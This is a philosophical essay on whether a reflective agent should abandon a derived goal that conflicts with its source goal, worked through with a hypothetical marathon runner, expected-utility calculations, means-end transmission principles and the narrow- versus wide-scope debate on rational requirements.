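# Whether a reflective agent should abandon a secondary goal once its conflict with the primary goal is pointed out

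## The question and the distinctions it needs

People adopt many of their goals to achieve other goals. For example, they save money to retire, or learn a language to take a job abroad. Sometimes the adopted goal later conflicts with the goal it was meant to serve. What someone should do when they discover this is a question about practical reason, which Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe in *Practical Reason* as the general human capacity to decide through reflection what to do.

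Ana, a hypothetical runner, began training for a marathon four years ago because she thought it would make her healthier. She runs five days a week and has a place in a race this autumn. Last week her doctor showed her scans of a stress fracture in her left shin, the second there in a year, and tests showing that her bones are thinning. The doctor told her that the training is the cause. Ana still wants both to be healthy and to train.

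Now that Ana has seen this, we can ask what she should do about the training, and whether something in her has gone wrong if she carries on. Both questions arise because she is a reflective agent, meaning that she can represent her own goals, ask why she has them and change them as a result. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and dies of it, but it can't understand this or reconsider what it is doing.

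### Source goals and derived goals

Ana took up marathon training for the sake of her health, so health is her source goal and marathon training is her derived goal. Many writers call such goals primary and secondary. Those terms are harmless as long as nobody takes them to measure how strongly she wants each goal, since on a given morning Ana may want to run much more than she wants healthy bones.

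An instrumental goal is a derived goal that the agent values only for what she expects it to bring about, and a final goal is one she pursues for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a man who wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to expect that the drug would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her, because he would still want to save her life.

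A derived goal need not be merely instrumental, because one can want a thing both for itself and as a means. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Ana's training is a derived goal, since she has it because she wants to be healthy, but if she has come to love running, it is no longer merely instrumental. A source goal also need not be final. Ana may want health so that she can see her children grow up, in which case health is itself a derived goal.

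The same entry describes a "realizer" desire, a desire for something that would be an instance of what one wants rather than a cause of it. For example, someone who wants to be tolerant, and so holds back from shouting at a drunk, is being tolerant by holding back. Ana might think of running this way, as part of what a healthy life is. The doctor's news would then be relevant to her idea of health as well as to her choice of means.

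"Final" should also be kept apart from "intrinsic", as Korsgaard argues in *Two distinctions in goodness*. In the usage set out in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), a thing has intrinsic value insofar as its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. Ana may treasure the shoes from her first race for their own sake, even though their value comes from their history and not from their internal properties. Calling a goal final therefore describes its place in someone's pursuits and leaves open where the value of its object comes from.

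### Where derived goals come from

Ana wanted to be healthy, reasoned that running would help, and so began training. Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of reasoning with a trip to buy chocolate. The supermarket has chocolate, the car will get you there, and the car needs keys, so you put the keys in your pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, you take the keys out again. You drop all the goals in the chain together, because you held each one only for the sake of the next.

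A derived goal can also persist through habit or attachment after the reasoning has stopped. The LessWrong wiki's *Subgoal Stomp* (2020) describes a person who sets out to get rich in order to live better and, after years of hard work, cares only about money and takes little pleasure in what it buys. This may have happened to Ana to some degree. She may run because it is Tuesday, or because she can't imagine herself as someone who doesn't run, and go months without thinking about her health.

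Yudkowsky, in *Lost Purposes* (2007), writes that he rarely sees people lose track of plans they devised themselves. He finds most lost purposes in large organisations, where different people set the targets, do the work and live with the results. One Soviet shoe factory, for example, exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. His remark about individuals is an impression, not the result of a study, and the workaholic is a counterexample. Duration may explain much of the difference, since a trip to the supermarket takes an hour and Ana has been training for four years.

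Finally, an outside process can give an agent a goal without the agent ever holding the source goal. The wiki's main example is natural selection. Humans care about survival, health, status and curiosity because caring about them helped their ancestors leave descendants, but humans don't aim to leave as many descendants as possible. Health, which is Ana's source goal when she reasons about her training, is therefore also a derived goal in this sense. (Natural selection is not an agent and has no goals, so "source goal" is used loosely here.) Designers and managers do have goals, and can give an agent a goal that serves theirs badly. For example, a manager who wants good software may pay her staff a bonus for each bug they find and fix, then discover that they are creating bugs that are easy to find.

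### How far the goals conflict

"Your training is damaging your health" could describe several situations. The conflict is total if everything that advances one goal sets back the other, as when any amount of marathon training would weaken Ana's bones without improving her health in any other way. It is partial if she can partly achieve both goals but not fully achieve both, perhaps because training strengthens her heart while it wears down her shins.

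The conflict may also arise only on some occasions, such as when Ana runs more than eighty kilometres in a week or runs on a fracture that hasn't healed. Derived goals are prone to this because people adopt them based on what usually works. In Yudkowsky's example, getting into the car usually helps you reach the supermarket, but you wouldn't tear the door off with a steam shovel to get in. The conflict can also come from how someone pursues the derived goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes a case, due to Ryan Millsap, in which Kenny has reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking one giant loaf would give him a loaf but leave no flour for the cake. The problem is the size of the loaf, and Ana's problem may likewise be one particular training plan.

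### What it means to be told

Ana hears of the conflict from a doctor rather than perceiving it directly. What the doctor tells her is evidence, which in Wallace and Kiesewetter's terms is a consideration that raises the likelihood of a proposition. Evidence can raise that likelihood a little or a lot.

Yudkowsky's sketch of an ideal decision-maker makes the point exact. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the utility of each outcome times its probability given the action:

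$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} U(O)\,P(O \mid A)$$

If the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0, the expected utility of each option equals her probability of survival, which is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The value of penicillin as a means depends entirely on these probabilities. New information about the drug changes that value but not the utility of her survival.

We can do the same for Ana with invented numbers. Let good health in ten years have utility 1 and poor health 0. Without the training, her chance of good health is 0.6. With it, the chance is 0.9 if the training is harmless and 0.2 if it is harmful. If she gives probability *h* to the training being harmful, its expected utility is 0.9 − 0.7*h*, which is higher than 0.6 when *h* is below about 0.43.

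She starts at *h* = 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A neighbour remarks that running ruins the legs. Neighbours say this about safe training nearly as often as about harmful training, so suppose the remark is 1.5 times as likely if her training is harmful. The odds move to 1.5 to 9, *h* rises to 0.14, and training is still the better option by a clear margin. If the scans and bone tests are 18 times as likely when her training is harmful, they would move the original odds to 2 to 1, with *h* at 0.67 and the expected utility of training at 0.43.

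Ana's training now does her health more harm than good. That does not settle what she should do, because she may also care about other things, including the running itself. The scans may leave little doubt that her current training is harmful but provide almost no evidence about whether running half the distance would be.

### Four ways to respond

Ana can drop the derived goal by withdrawing from the race and stopping her training. She can keep both goals, run the marathon, and accept worse bones than she might have had. She can revise the source goal, perhaps by deciding that she cares about feeling vigorous now and much less about her bones at seventy. Or she can dispute that there is a conflict, by seeking a second opinion or attributing the problem to her old shoes.

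Keeping both goals and revising the source goal may look identical from outside, since Ana runs either way. But if she keeps both, she still regards the damage to her bones as a loss, whereas if she revises her idea of health, she no longer regards some of it that way. Disputing the conflict differs from both because it is a factual claim, and Ana can be wrong about it. Sensible people choose each of the four responses in the right circumstances, but each can also be misused. Ana could even use the conflict as a pretext for dropping the training if she was already tired of it.

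### Three standards for a malfunction

Saying that Ana malfunctions if she carries on means that she fails by some standard, and at least three standards could apply.

One is coherence, which is how well her intentions and beliefs fit together, whatever their merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a person as incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Ana fits this description if she intends to restore her health, believes that she will do so only if she now intends to stop training, and does not intend to stop. Because the description includes the word "now", she is not incoherent if she plans to decide about stopping after the autumn race and believes that this will be soon enough.

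This criticism requires no medical knowledge. Ana's coach and her doctor may disagree about whether she should race and still agree that her attitudes clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes this as one of the marks of such judgements. The fault lies in the combination of attitudes, so the rule against it is what philosophers call a wide-scope requirement, which forbids the combination without settling which attitude should go. Coherence can also be local, meaning that some of a person's intentions and actions fit together even though they conflict with what the person wants most. If a man wants health above all else but intends, out of habit, to smoke, his further intention to light up fits his intention to smoke. In the same way, Ana's setting her alarm fits her intention to run tomorrow.

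Another standard is the agent's reasons, the considerations that count for and against what she does. Philosophers disagree about where reasons come from. On a desire-based theory, they depend on what the agent most wants, so a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else ought to start one. On a value-based theory, they depend on what is worth wanting, so he presumably ought not to. Reasons may also depend on either the facts or the agent's evidence. In an example of John Broome's, the fish in front of Lois contains salmonella, but she has no way of knowing this. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, yet it would be odd to call her irrational for eating it. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, think the most promising way to explain rationality as responsiveness to reasons is to make the reasons relative to the evidence, though they add that this is not easy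 to make precise.

The remaining standard is function, meaning what a trait or device was selected or designed to do. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, treat incoherence itself as a sign that a person's rational capacities are working badly, but do not conclude that she always has a reason to be coherent. This sense of "functioning" involves no history of selection and belongs with the standard of coherence.

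Ana can meet one of these standards while failing another. Before the appointment, she was in Lois's position. Her attitudes fitted together and her evidence supported the training, but the facts were already against it. Suppose that after the appointment she misreads the scans and honestly concludes that they show an old injury. She is still coherent, because she does not believe that she must stop training, but she fails to respond to her evidence. Now suppose instead that she believes the doctor and still intends to get healthy, but can't bring herself to intend to stop training, which she thinks is the only way to do it. She is then incoherent. If the clinic has mixed up two patients' files and Ana's bones are in fact fine, she is also doing what the facts support.

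Whether something in an agent is functioning properly is a separate question from whether she is coherent or responds well to evidence. Suppose natural selection favoured the elation of a long run because it kept hunters on the trail of their prey. When that elation carries Ana through another ten kilometres on a cracked shin, it is working as selection shaped it to work, however badly she is doing by the other two standards. If instead the nerves in her leg had failed, so that the first fracture never hurt and she ran on it for a month, something in her would have malfunctioned, but neither her coherence nor her response to the evidence would have been at fault.

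## How a derived goal gets its claim on the agent

Here, a goal has a claim on an agent when she has a reason to pursue it. On the simplest account, a derived goal matters exactly as far as she can expect it to serve the goals she adopted it for. Ana has a reason to be healthy, so she also has a reason to train for a marathon as long as training is a good way to become healthy. If the training stops helping, she no longer has that reason to train.

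### The value of Ana's training

We can calculate how strong this claim is. For each source goal, take its value and multiply it by the change that the derived goal makes to its probability. Then add up the results and subtract the cost of pursuing the derived goal:

$$\text{Net value}(D) = \sum_i V_i\,[P(S_i \mid D) - P(S_i \mid \text{not } D)] - C$$

Here $D$ is the derived goal, each $S_i$ is a source goal with value $V_i$, and $C$ is the cost. The result is the expected utility of pursuing $D$ minus that of not pursuing it, provided the values of the source goals add together.

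Suppose that Ana values good health at 100 and that the early mornings and race fees of training subtract 5. The probabilities are again invented, and the effects are milder than before. Until she saw the doctor, Ana thought training raised her chance of good health from 0.60 to 0.75, so its net value was 100 × 0.15 − 5 = 10. After the doctor's report, she thinks training lowers that chance from 0.60 to 0.50, so its net value is now 100 × (−0.10) − 5 = −15.

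Ana could also have had a reason to stop training without any conflict between her goals. Training has a value of −5 in itself, so it is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of good health above 0.65. If the doctor had told her that it made no difference to her health, its net value would have been −5.

People who disagree about why health matters can still agree on this calculation. In *Ends to Means*, Bedke (2017) treats a person's ends as whatever she has an underived reason to do or bring about, and leaves open whether those reasons depend on her desires. The 100 could therefore measure how much Ana wants to be healthy, or how much her health is worth regardless of whether she wants it.

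### Goals with more than one source

Many goals serve several others at once. Ana trains with a running group, and most of her close friends belong to it. Suppose these friendships are worth 40 to her, and she will keep them with probability 0.9 if she trains and 0.5 if she stops. The difference of 0.4 adds 40 × 0.4 = 16 to the value of training, which brings the total to −10 + 16 − 5 = +1.

A conflict with one source goal is therefore not decisive when the derived goal has other sources. Ana can be right to train even if the doctor is right that training harms her health. But the margin is so small that the total would fall just below zero if the friendships were worth 37 instead of 40. Ana also has to avoid counting anything twice. If she values health at 100 partly because healthy people find it easier to keep their friends, some of the 40 is already in the 100.

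Before she relies on the friendships to justify training, she should ask whether she could keep them in a less burdensome way. The group has supper together on Thursdays. Suppose that going to the suppers without training would keep the friendships with probability 0.85, have a disutility of 2, and not affect her bones. The suppers are then worth 40 × 0.35 − 2 = 12, far more than the training. If she also trained, the probability would rise only from 0.85 to 0.9, which is worth 2, and she would be worse off by 13 overall than if she only went to the suppers.

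The friendships gave Ana a reason to train only because she was comparing training with losing touch. A second source of reasons can also settle the choice between two ways of reaching the same end. Jonathan Way's entry on instrumental rationality in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone travelling from London to Paris. Flying may be the best way to get there, but a slower route could be the rational choice if it lets the traveller visit friends on the way.

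### Measuring the difference a goal makes

The formula uses the change in probability because a high probability alone is weak evidence that an action is a means to an end. Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, imagines finishing an evening of heavy drinking with a bar fight. He would very probably still live past midnight, but nobody would call the fight a means to that end.

The change must also come from the action itself. Bedke discusses Niko Kolodny's example of a boxer who makes a telltale movement before every punch. A punch is more likely to land when he has just made the movement, but the movement doesn't help it land. Ana could misread health statistics in a similar way. If marathon runners are healthier than other people mainly because ill people don't take up running, comparing the two groups would exaggerate what running can do for her.

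Philosophers disagree about what to compare the action with. One proposal subtracts the probability of the end before we know whether the person will act. Kolodny objects that on this measure, the more likely someone is to do something, the less reason she has to do it. Suppose Ana is 90 per cent likely to carry on training. Her overall chance of good health is then 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.51, so the measured harm of training is only 0.01, although training would lower her chance from 0.60 to 0.50. Stegenga replies that only this end's contribution shrinks, and her other reasons for the action need not. That is a fair defence of the measure, but when Ana is deciding whether to carry on, the harm shouldn't look smaller to her because she is likely to do so. Comparing training with not training avoids this problem.

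Bedke compares each action with the available action that would make the end least likely. If Ana's worst option is to run every day on the unhealed fracture, with a 0.30 chance of good health, then her current training counts as a means to health because it gives her a 0.50 chance. That sounds odd, but it doesn't affect her choice, because resting gives her a 0.60 chance and is still better for her health. The baseline can affect whether a goal has "some claim", but not which of two options serves the end better.

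Bedke also argues that an action should get credit for how much it raises the probability of the end, even if something else is likely to bring that end about. Suppose a country has fired an interceptor at an incoming warhead, with a 0.5 chance of stopping it. A second interceptor would raise the chance to 0.75, and an electromagnetic pulse would raise it to 0.7. The pulse has a 0.4 chance of being what stops the warhead, while the second interceptor has only a 0.25 chance, since it matters only if the first one misses. The country still has more reason to fire the second interceptor, because it needs the warhead stopped, regardless of what stops it.

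### How reasons pass from ends to means

Philosophers often discuss these questions in terms of reasons instead of numbers. A reason transmits when having a reason for an end gives someone a reason for the means. The entry on instrumental rationality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out six simple transmission principles. Some concern necessary means, without which you can't achieve the end, and others concern sufficient means, which guarantee it. They also differ over what passes to the means: an "ought", a reason as strong as the reason for the end, or just some reason. (You can have some reason to do what you ought not to do, because other reasons may outweigh it.)

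Each principle faces counterexamples. Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying would get you there, but the ticket costs more than you would earn and you could travel free on a merchant ship, so it is false that you ought to fly. Killing yourself would end your hunger pangs, but many people would deny that hunger gives you any reason to kill yourself. A college reformer may be able to improve a policy only by killing the old don who vetoes every change, but it sounds wrong to say that the reformer has even a weak reason to kill him.

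In one example, a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to relieve the pain. The second drug would help cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it.

Finally, Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Jackson and Pargetter, ought to review a book. He can review it only if he accepts the commission, but if he accepts he will very probably never write the review. It is doubtful that he ought to accept. The cases tell against different principles:

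| What passes to the means | Trouble for necessary means | Trouble for sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| "Ought" | Professor Procrastinate | The flight to Alaska |
| An equally strong reason | Professor Procrastinate; killing the don | Suicide to end hunger; the second drug |
| Some reason | Killing the don | Suicide to end hunger; the second drug |

The value formula handles most of these cases without a special rule. It subtracts the price of the flight. The second drug leaves the probability of relief unchanged, so it adds no value. If the review is worth 100, the formula subtracts 10 for accepting the commission, and Procrastinate has a 0.05 chance of writing the review, then accepting is worth −5 to him. It would be worth 85 to a reliable colleague with a 0.95 chance.

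The killings are more awkward, because the formula gives each of them a small positive term as well as an enormous negative one. Some philosophers, including Raz, reply that there is a reason for them, and that mentioning it only sounds odd because the reasons against are so much stronger. Others reject this explanation, but the disagreement doesn't affect what the reformer should do.

### What Procrastinate should expect of himself

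The formula treats Procrastinate's future laziness as a fact to predict, like the weather. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects to one version of this view, on which Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline. Procrastinate can't do both, which violates the principle that a person can always do everything she ought to do. Kiesewetter thinks we should keep the principle and say that Procrastinate ought to accept. White (2016) replies in *Transmission Failures* that this defence needs unqualified versions of that principle and another about the transmission of reasons, and that we should not accept them in that form.

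Ana could face the same problem. Suppose that running three short sessions a week with the group would raise her chance of good health to 0.65, keep her friendships with probability 0.9, and cost 3. This would be worth 5 + 16 − 3 = 18, more than the Thursday suppers, which are worth 12. But suppose she also knows that if she rejoins the group, she is 80 per cent likely to slide back into full training, which is worth 1. Rejoining then has an expected value of 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.4, so the suppers are the better choice.

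I think we can advise Ana to go to the suppers and still accept that she would be at fault for sliding back, since she is able to stop at three sessions. Choosing a plan that she knows she probably won't follow would be a poor way to protect her bones.

### Raz's Facilitative Principle

Joseph Raz's version of transmission is more careful than the six simple principles. His Facilitative Principle, from *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), applies when someone has an undefeated reason to take an action, meaning a reason that competing reasons do not defeat. That person then has a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans open to them that would make the action possible. Someone with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has a reason to drive, take the train, or take the bus, but not to do all three.

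This reason lasts only while the plan is feasible and has a reasonable chance of working. Raz imagines that he has a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today, and therefore a reason to buy a plane ticket. When he learns that a strike has grounded the flights, he still has a reason to visit her but no longer has a reason to buy the ticket. Ana is in the same position after the doctor's report. Her reason to be healthy is just as strong, but it no longer supports the training.

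Your reason to take the means to an end also disappears if stronger reasons defeat your reason for the end. Suppose you can see only one of three good films tonight, and two of them are equally good choices and better than the third. You have a reason to buy a ticket for either of the better two, but no reason to buy one for the third, even though it is worth seeing.

For Raz, none of this depends on what the person has chosen to pursue. He describes Annabel, who cares only about her career. In his view, she still has a reason to feed her two-year-old child, and so a reason to buy food, while a man who sets out to murder someone does not thereby gain a reason to buy poison. If Raz is right, Ana's adopting the marathon as a goal four years ago did not in itself give her a reason to train. On a desire-based theory, wanting to be healthy might give her one, but that reason would still come from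 the source goal.

### When value does not pass down a chain

Under Raz's principle, people have reasons to follow whole plans, but only conditional reasons to take the steps within them. Millsap's case of Kenny shows why this matters. Kenny's display needs a loaf and a cake, but baking a giant loaf would leave no flour for the cake. If we apply a transmission principle only to the link between baking a loaf and baking a giant one, Kenny's reason to bake a loaf gives him a reason to bake the giant loaf, even though no plan for the whole display includes it.

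Passing reasons along one link at a time can give even stranger results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument, also from Millsap, that would give people a reason to do anything. For Ana to be healthy, it must be true that either she is healthy or she paints her front door green. Painting the door would be enough to make that true. If reasons pass to both necessary and sufficient means, her reason to be healthy gives her a reason to paint the door. This is a mistake, because painting the door would do nothing for her health.

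*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a proposal for designing a benevolent artificial intelligence, describes the general pattern. Suppose that C usually leads to B, and B usually leads to A. C may still never lead to A, because it may produce only the cases of B that don't lead to A. If you want A, B is usually worth having, but C is not.

Suppose Ana looks back over 100 weeks in which she completed her training plan. She trained normally in 95 of them, and 76 of those weeks helped her. In the other five, she completed the plan by running on an injury with strong painkillers, and none of those weeks helped her. Completing the plan therefore helped her 76 per cent of the time. Painkillers reliably let her complete it, so she might conclude that taking them gives her a 0.76 chance of benefiting, when the chance is actually zero.

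Written out, with A for the benefit, B for completing the plan and C for taking the painkillers, the correct calculation is:

$$P(A \mid C) = P(B \mid C)\,P(A \mid B, C) + P(\text{not } B \mid C)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B, C)$$

Ana multiplied $P(B \mid C)$ by $P(A \mid B)$. This shortcut works if the benefit can come only from completing the plan and doesn't depend on how she completes it. Here, whether she gets the benefit does depend on how she completes the plan. A derived goal can therefore be good in general and still give her no reason to take a particular step towards it.

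### Goals with no standing of their own

Yudkowsky's proposal takes the simplest account as far as it will go. In what he calls a causal goal system, a state is desirable either in itself or because the system predicts that it will lead to something desirable. The derived desirability lasts only as long as the prediction does. In his example, an event A is better than its absence by 14.81. A new event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If A's advantage falls to 10.06, the new event's desirability falls to 8.35. (This assumes that A would not happen otherwise. If A already had a 50 per cent chance, the new event would add only 33 per cent of A's value.)

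Yudkowsky describes an artificial intelligence with one ultimate goal, Friendliness, which roughly means benefiting people. It would want everything else, including its own improvement, for the sake of that goal. If self-improvement stopped serving Friendliness, it would no longer be desirable at all, so Friendliness would have nothing to outweigh. Similarly, if Ana valued training only for her health, the doctor's report would leave her with one goal and a corrected belief about how to achieve it, rather than two conflicting goals.

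Yudkowsky thinks that a system with unlimited computing power could do without derived goals, because it could work out how far each possible action would serve its ultimate goals. Derived goals spare a limited system this calculation, much as a chess player counts pieces even though they matter only for winning. He develops the point in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, where the formula for expected utility contains no instrumental values. They appear only when we describe the events between an action and its outcome and notice that some of those events usually lead to things we want.

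*Lost Purposes* calls it silly to suppose that instrumental value could become independent of the value it came from. To show how to keep the two together, it cites Miyamoto Musashi's advice that every parry or strike in a sword fight should also be a movement to cut the enemy. A student who has learned to parry from someone else may not know what each parry is for, and so may not notice when the usual move won't work. The same could happen to Ana if she follows her coach's plan without knowing why it includes a long run every Sunday.

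This account of merely instrumental goals is persuasive, but partly because it builds the answer into the definition. If we value something only for what it brings about, it has no value to us when it brings about nothing we want. The account can't show that Ana's training, or any other goal a person actually has, is merely instrumental.

### What the account leaves out

Ana can't recalculate the value of every goal each morning. She would need to know what all her goals are for, and Yudkowsky doubts that people do. He thinks we probably don't store the full history of how we came to value things, and have to reconstruct it by asking what we would do in imagined situations. Ana might ask whether she would still train if all her friends left the group. If she would, the friendships are not her only remaining reason for training.

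Most of the time, an agent has to rely on an old conclusion, such as "training is good for me", without going back over the reasons. Rethinking also has drawbacks, which can sometimes justify sticking with a plan. Yudkowsky allows for rules that a person follows even when they seem pointless on a particular day. For example, someone who always leaves for the airport half an hour early may waste the time on most trips. But she can't foresee everything that might delay her, and missing a flight is far worse than waiting for one. We could say the rule is still instrumental, because it benefits her over many trips, but she follows it without checking whether it will help on this one.

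The account also explains less about goals that are no longer merely instrumental. Yudkowsky himself says that there is no clear way to pick out a single level of the human mind where our ultimate goals are. If Ana now loves running for its own sake, we can add it to the list of things she values. If it is worth 20 to her, and she can have it only by training, then the value of training with her friends rises from +1 to +21. But this calculation assumes the value of 20, so it can't show whether she should value running that much when she took it up only because she thought it would make her healthy.

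## What coherence requires once the conflict is seen

Suppose a month has passed since Ana saw the doctor. She still intends to restore her health and to train for marathons, and she believes she will restore her health only if she stops training. These attitudes clash, but it is harder to say which she should change, and whether the clash counts against the training in particular.

### When two goals are incoherent

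Ana breaks two rules of coherence. She breaks the means-end rule because she intends to recover but doesn't intend the step she thinks recovery requires. She also breaks the rule against intending two things while believing she can't do both.

Both rules are about intentions, so Ana can want incompatible things without breaking either. If she decides to race and accept worse bone health, she no longer intends to recover fully, though she may still wish she could and regret the damage. She is incoherent only if she also keeps planning to recover fully.

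Ana also needs time to adjust. She could still have had the race in her plans on the drive home from the clinic without being irrational. Brunero allows for such a grace period in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, though he doubts that anyone can say exactly how long it lasts. To set that question aside, he imagines that he intends to swim in a race and knows he must register, but doesn't intend to register. Other people have pointed out the conflict and given him plenty of time to think, and registration is about to close. Ana is in much the same position after a month if her bones can't wait any longer.

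Ana doesn't have to intend everything that recovery will involve. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dentist who intends to pull a tooth must intend to use her instruments, but she doesn't have to intend the pain she knows she will cause. Similarly, Ana must intend to stop training, but she doesn't have to intend to disappoint her coach.

The means-end rule also applies only if she believes stopping is necessary. In one of the earlier calculations, training left her with a 0.43 chance of good health. If she believes this, she doesn't think recovery requires her to stop. She is choosing a worse option than she could, which is a mistake about value, not an inconsistency between her attitudes. Many real conflicts between goals are like this.

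In an intermediate case, Ana believes outright that she must stop, but thinks there is a very small chance that she would recover without stopping. One could argue that she may still rationally intend to recover. The encyclopedia suggests instead that recovery is her goal or aim, but not something she intends.

### Narrow and wide scope

Ana can end the conflict by deciding to stop training, giving up her intention to recover, or giving up her belief that recovery requires stopping. Sergio Tenenbaum, whose theory Brunero discusses, holds that people who realise they can't achieve all their ends should abandon at least one end from the smallest set that can't be achieved together. If Ana is also learning Italian, giving that up won't help. But this rule doesn't settle whether she should give up the training or the recovery.

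Philosophers disagree about whether the means-end rule settles it. Write $I_E$ for intending the end, $B$ for believing that one will achieve it only if one intends the means, $I_M$ for intending the means, and $R$ for "rationality requires that". The rule then has two readings:

$$\text{Narrow scope:}\quad (I_E \land B) \rightarrow R(I_M)$$

$$\text{Wide scope:}\quad R\,[(I_E \land B) \rightarrow I_M]$$

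On the narrow-scope reading, Ana's intention to recover and her belief about training jointly require her to intend to stop. On the wide-scope reading, the requirement applies to the whole conditional, so she can satisfy it by intending to stop, giving up her intention to recover, or revising her belief.

The narrow-scope reading has a sensible result in Ana's case but much worse results in others. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If people ought to do what rationality requires, the narrow-scope rule implies that he ought to intend to kill his rival. He would have created this obligation just by intending to stay in power, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

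On the wide-scope reading, the ruler ought to give up his intention to stay in power, revise his belief, or intend to kill his rival. It doesn't follow that he ought to intend the killing. That would require a further principle: if rationality requires that *p* implies *q*, and *p* is true, then rationality requires *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this principle as questionable and widely rejected.

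Ana's case shows another problem with the narrow-scope rule. She also intends to run the marathon, and believes she will run it only if she intends to keep training. The rule therefore requires her to intend to keep training, but because she also intends to recover, it requires her to intend to stop. Derived goals that conflict with the goals they came from will often produce contradictory requirements like these. Broome has discussed conflicts between narrow-scope requirements, and Kolodny (2007) suggests a reply to an argument based on Broome's observations. The wide-scope rule avoids the contradiction, because Ana can satisfy both requirements by giving up either the recovery or the race.

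The wide-scope reading faces a problem when people can't change their minds. Suppose the ruler can give up neither his intention nor his belief. He can then become coherent only by intending to kill his rival. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do, then he ought to intend to kill his rival after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* traces this argument to Kieran Setiya, who drew on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan.

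Suppose Ana is unable to stop intending to train. She can become coherent only by giving up on recovery or by disbelieving her doctor, so the same reasoning implies that she ought to do one or the other. It would be strange if this inability gave her a reason to doubt a scan. One reply is to reject the principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever is necessary for it. The Professor Procrastinate case already cast doubt on that principle.

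### Whether the three ways out are equally rational

Ana might think, "I'm not going to stop running, so the problem must be my old shoes." If she comes to believe this, she makes her attitudes coherent by fooling herself.

Mark Schroeder uses cases like this to object to wide scope. His example is someone who believes she ought to do something but doesn't intend to. She could follow her conscience and form the intention, or she could rationalise, which means dropping the belief because she isn't going to act on it anyway. A wide-scope rule treats these as equally good ways of satisfying it, and Schroeder thinks this shows that the rule is wrong. Kolodny, Bedke and Kiesewetter have also raised objections from symmetry. In the means-end case, giving up the belief about the means seems less rational than either giving up the end or intending the means. Giving up the end can also look more like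 escaping the requirement than complying with it.

Some critics deny that a person can satisfy a rational requirement by giving up the attitude that triggers it. *Asymmetry, Scope, and Rational Consistency* (Fink 2010) explores what would follow if they are right. When a person's belief that she ought to act triggers a requirement to act, she could satisfy that requirement only by acting, not by giving up the belief.

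Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, agrees that following your conscience is better than rationalising, but denies that the wide-scope rule has to explain why. The rule forbids a combination of attitudes. Being rational also involves forming and dropping attitudes for appropriate reasons, which Way thinks is governed by separate "basing principles". We need such principles anyway, because someone can believe something it is rational to believe, but only through wishful thinking.

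He sketches two ways to spell them out. On the first, one attitude is a proper basis for another only if the other must be correct whenever the first is. Ana may be right both that she won't stop training and that she will recover only if she stops, so her belief that she won't stop is not a proper basis for giving up her belief about recovery. On the second, a belief is a proper basis for dropping an attitude only if what is believed would, if true, be a reason against that attitude. A new scan showing healthy bone would be a reason against the diagnosis, but Ana's stubbornness is not.

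Schroeder anticipated such an answer and thought it would turn wide scope back into narrow scope. If one principle forbade Ana to change her belief and another forbade her to give up her end, she could be coherent only by intending to stop training. Way's principles are weaker. They forbid Ana to drop the belief on the ground that she won't stop training, but she could still drop it because of a second opinion. She could also give up on recovery if she found that it mattered less to her than the race. Giving it up merely because she won't stop training would usually be irresolute.

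John Brunero and Sam Shpall similarly defend wide scope by arguing that a wide-scope rule can be correct without being the whole of rationality. This seems right, but it means the rule can show only that something in Ana's attitudes has to change. To find out what, we have to look at her evidence, her reasons, and what each attitude is based on.

### What the training rests on

The wide-scope rule treats Ana's recovery and her training alike. But she took up training for the sake of her health, and this suggests an argument, applicable only to derived goals, for dropping the training.

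Suppose Ana trains only for her health. If she gives up the training, she can still want to be healthy for the same reasons as before. If she gives up on her health instead, the conflict ends, but she no longer has a reason to train. Her only other option is to disbelieve the doctor, and she has no good evidence for that. So she should stop training whether or not she keeps health as a goal.

For example, with the earlier figures, if Ana stopped caring about her health altogether, the harm would no longer count, but training would still have a net value of −5. Caring less about her health therefore could not make training worthwhile.

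The argument depends heavily on the word "only". With her friendships included, training was worth +1. If she then stopped caring about health, the value of training would rise to 16 − 5 = +11. She could keep the derived goal after giving up the source goal, because her friendships would still give her a reason to train.

This argument doesn't depend on the clash between the goals, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for the pressure to drop a derived goal. If Ana trained only for her health and training made no difference to it, her intentions wouldn't conflict, but she should still stop. If she has instead come to love running more than she values her bones, she must resolve the clash, but perhaps not by giving up running.

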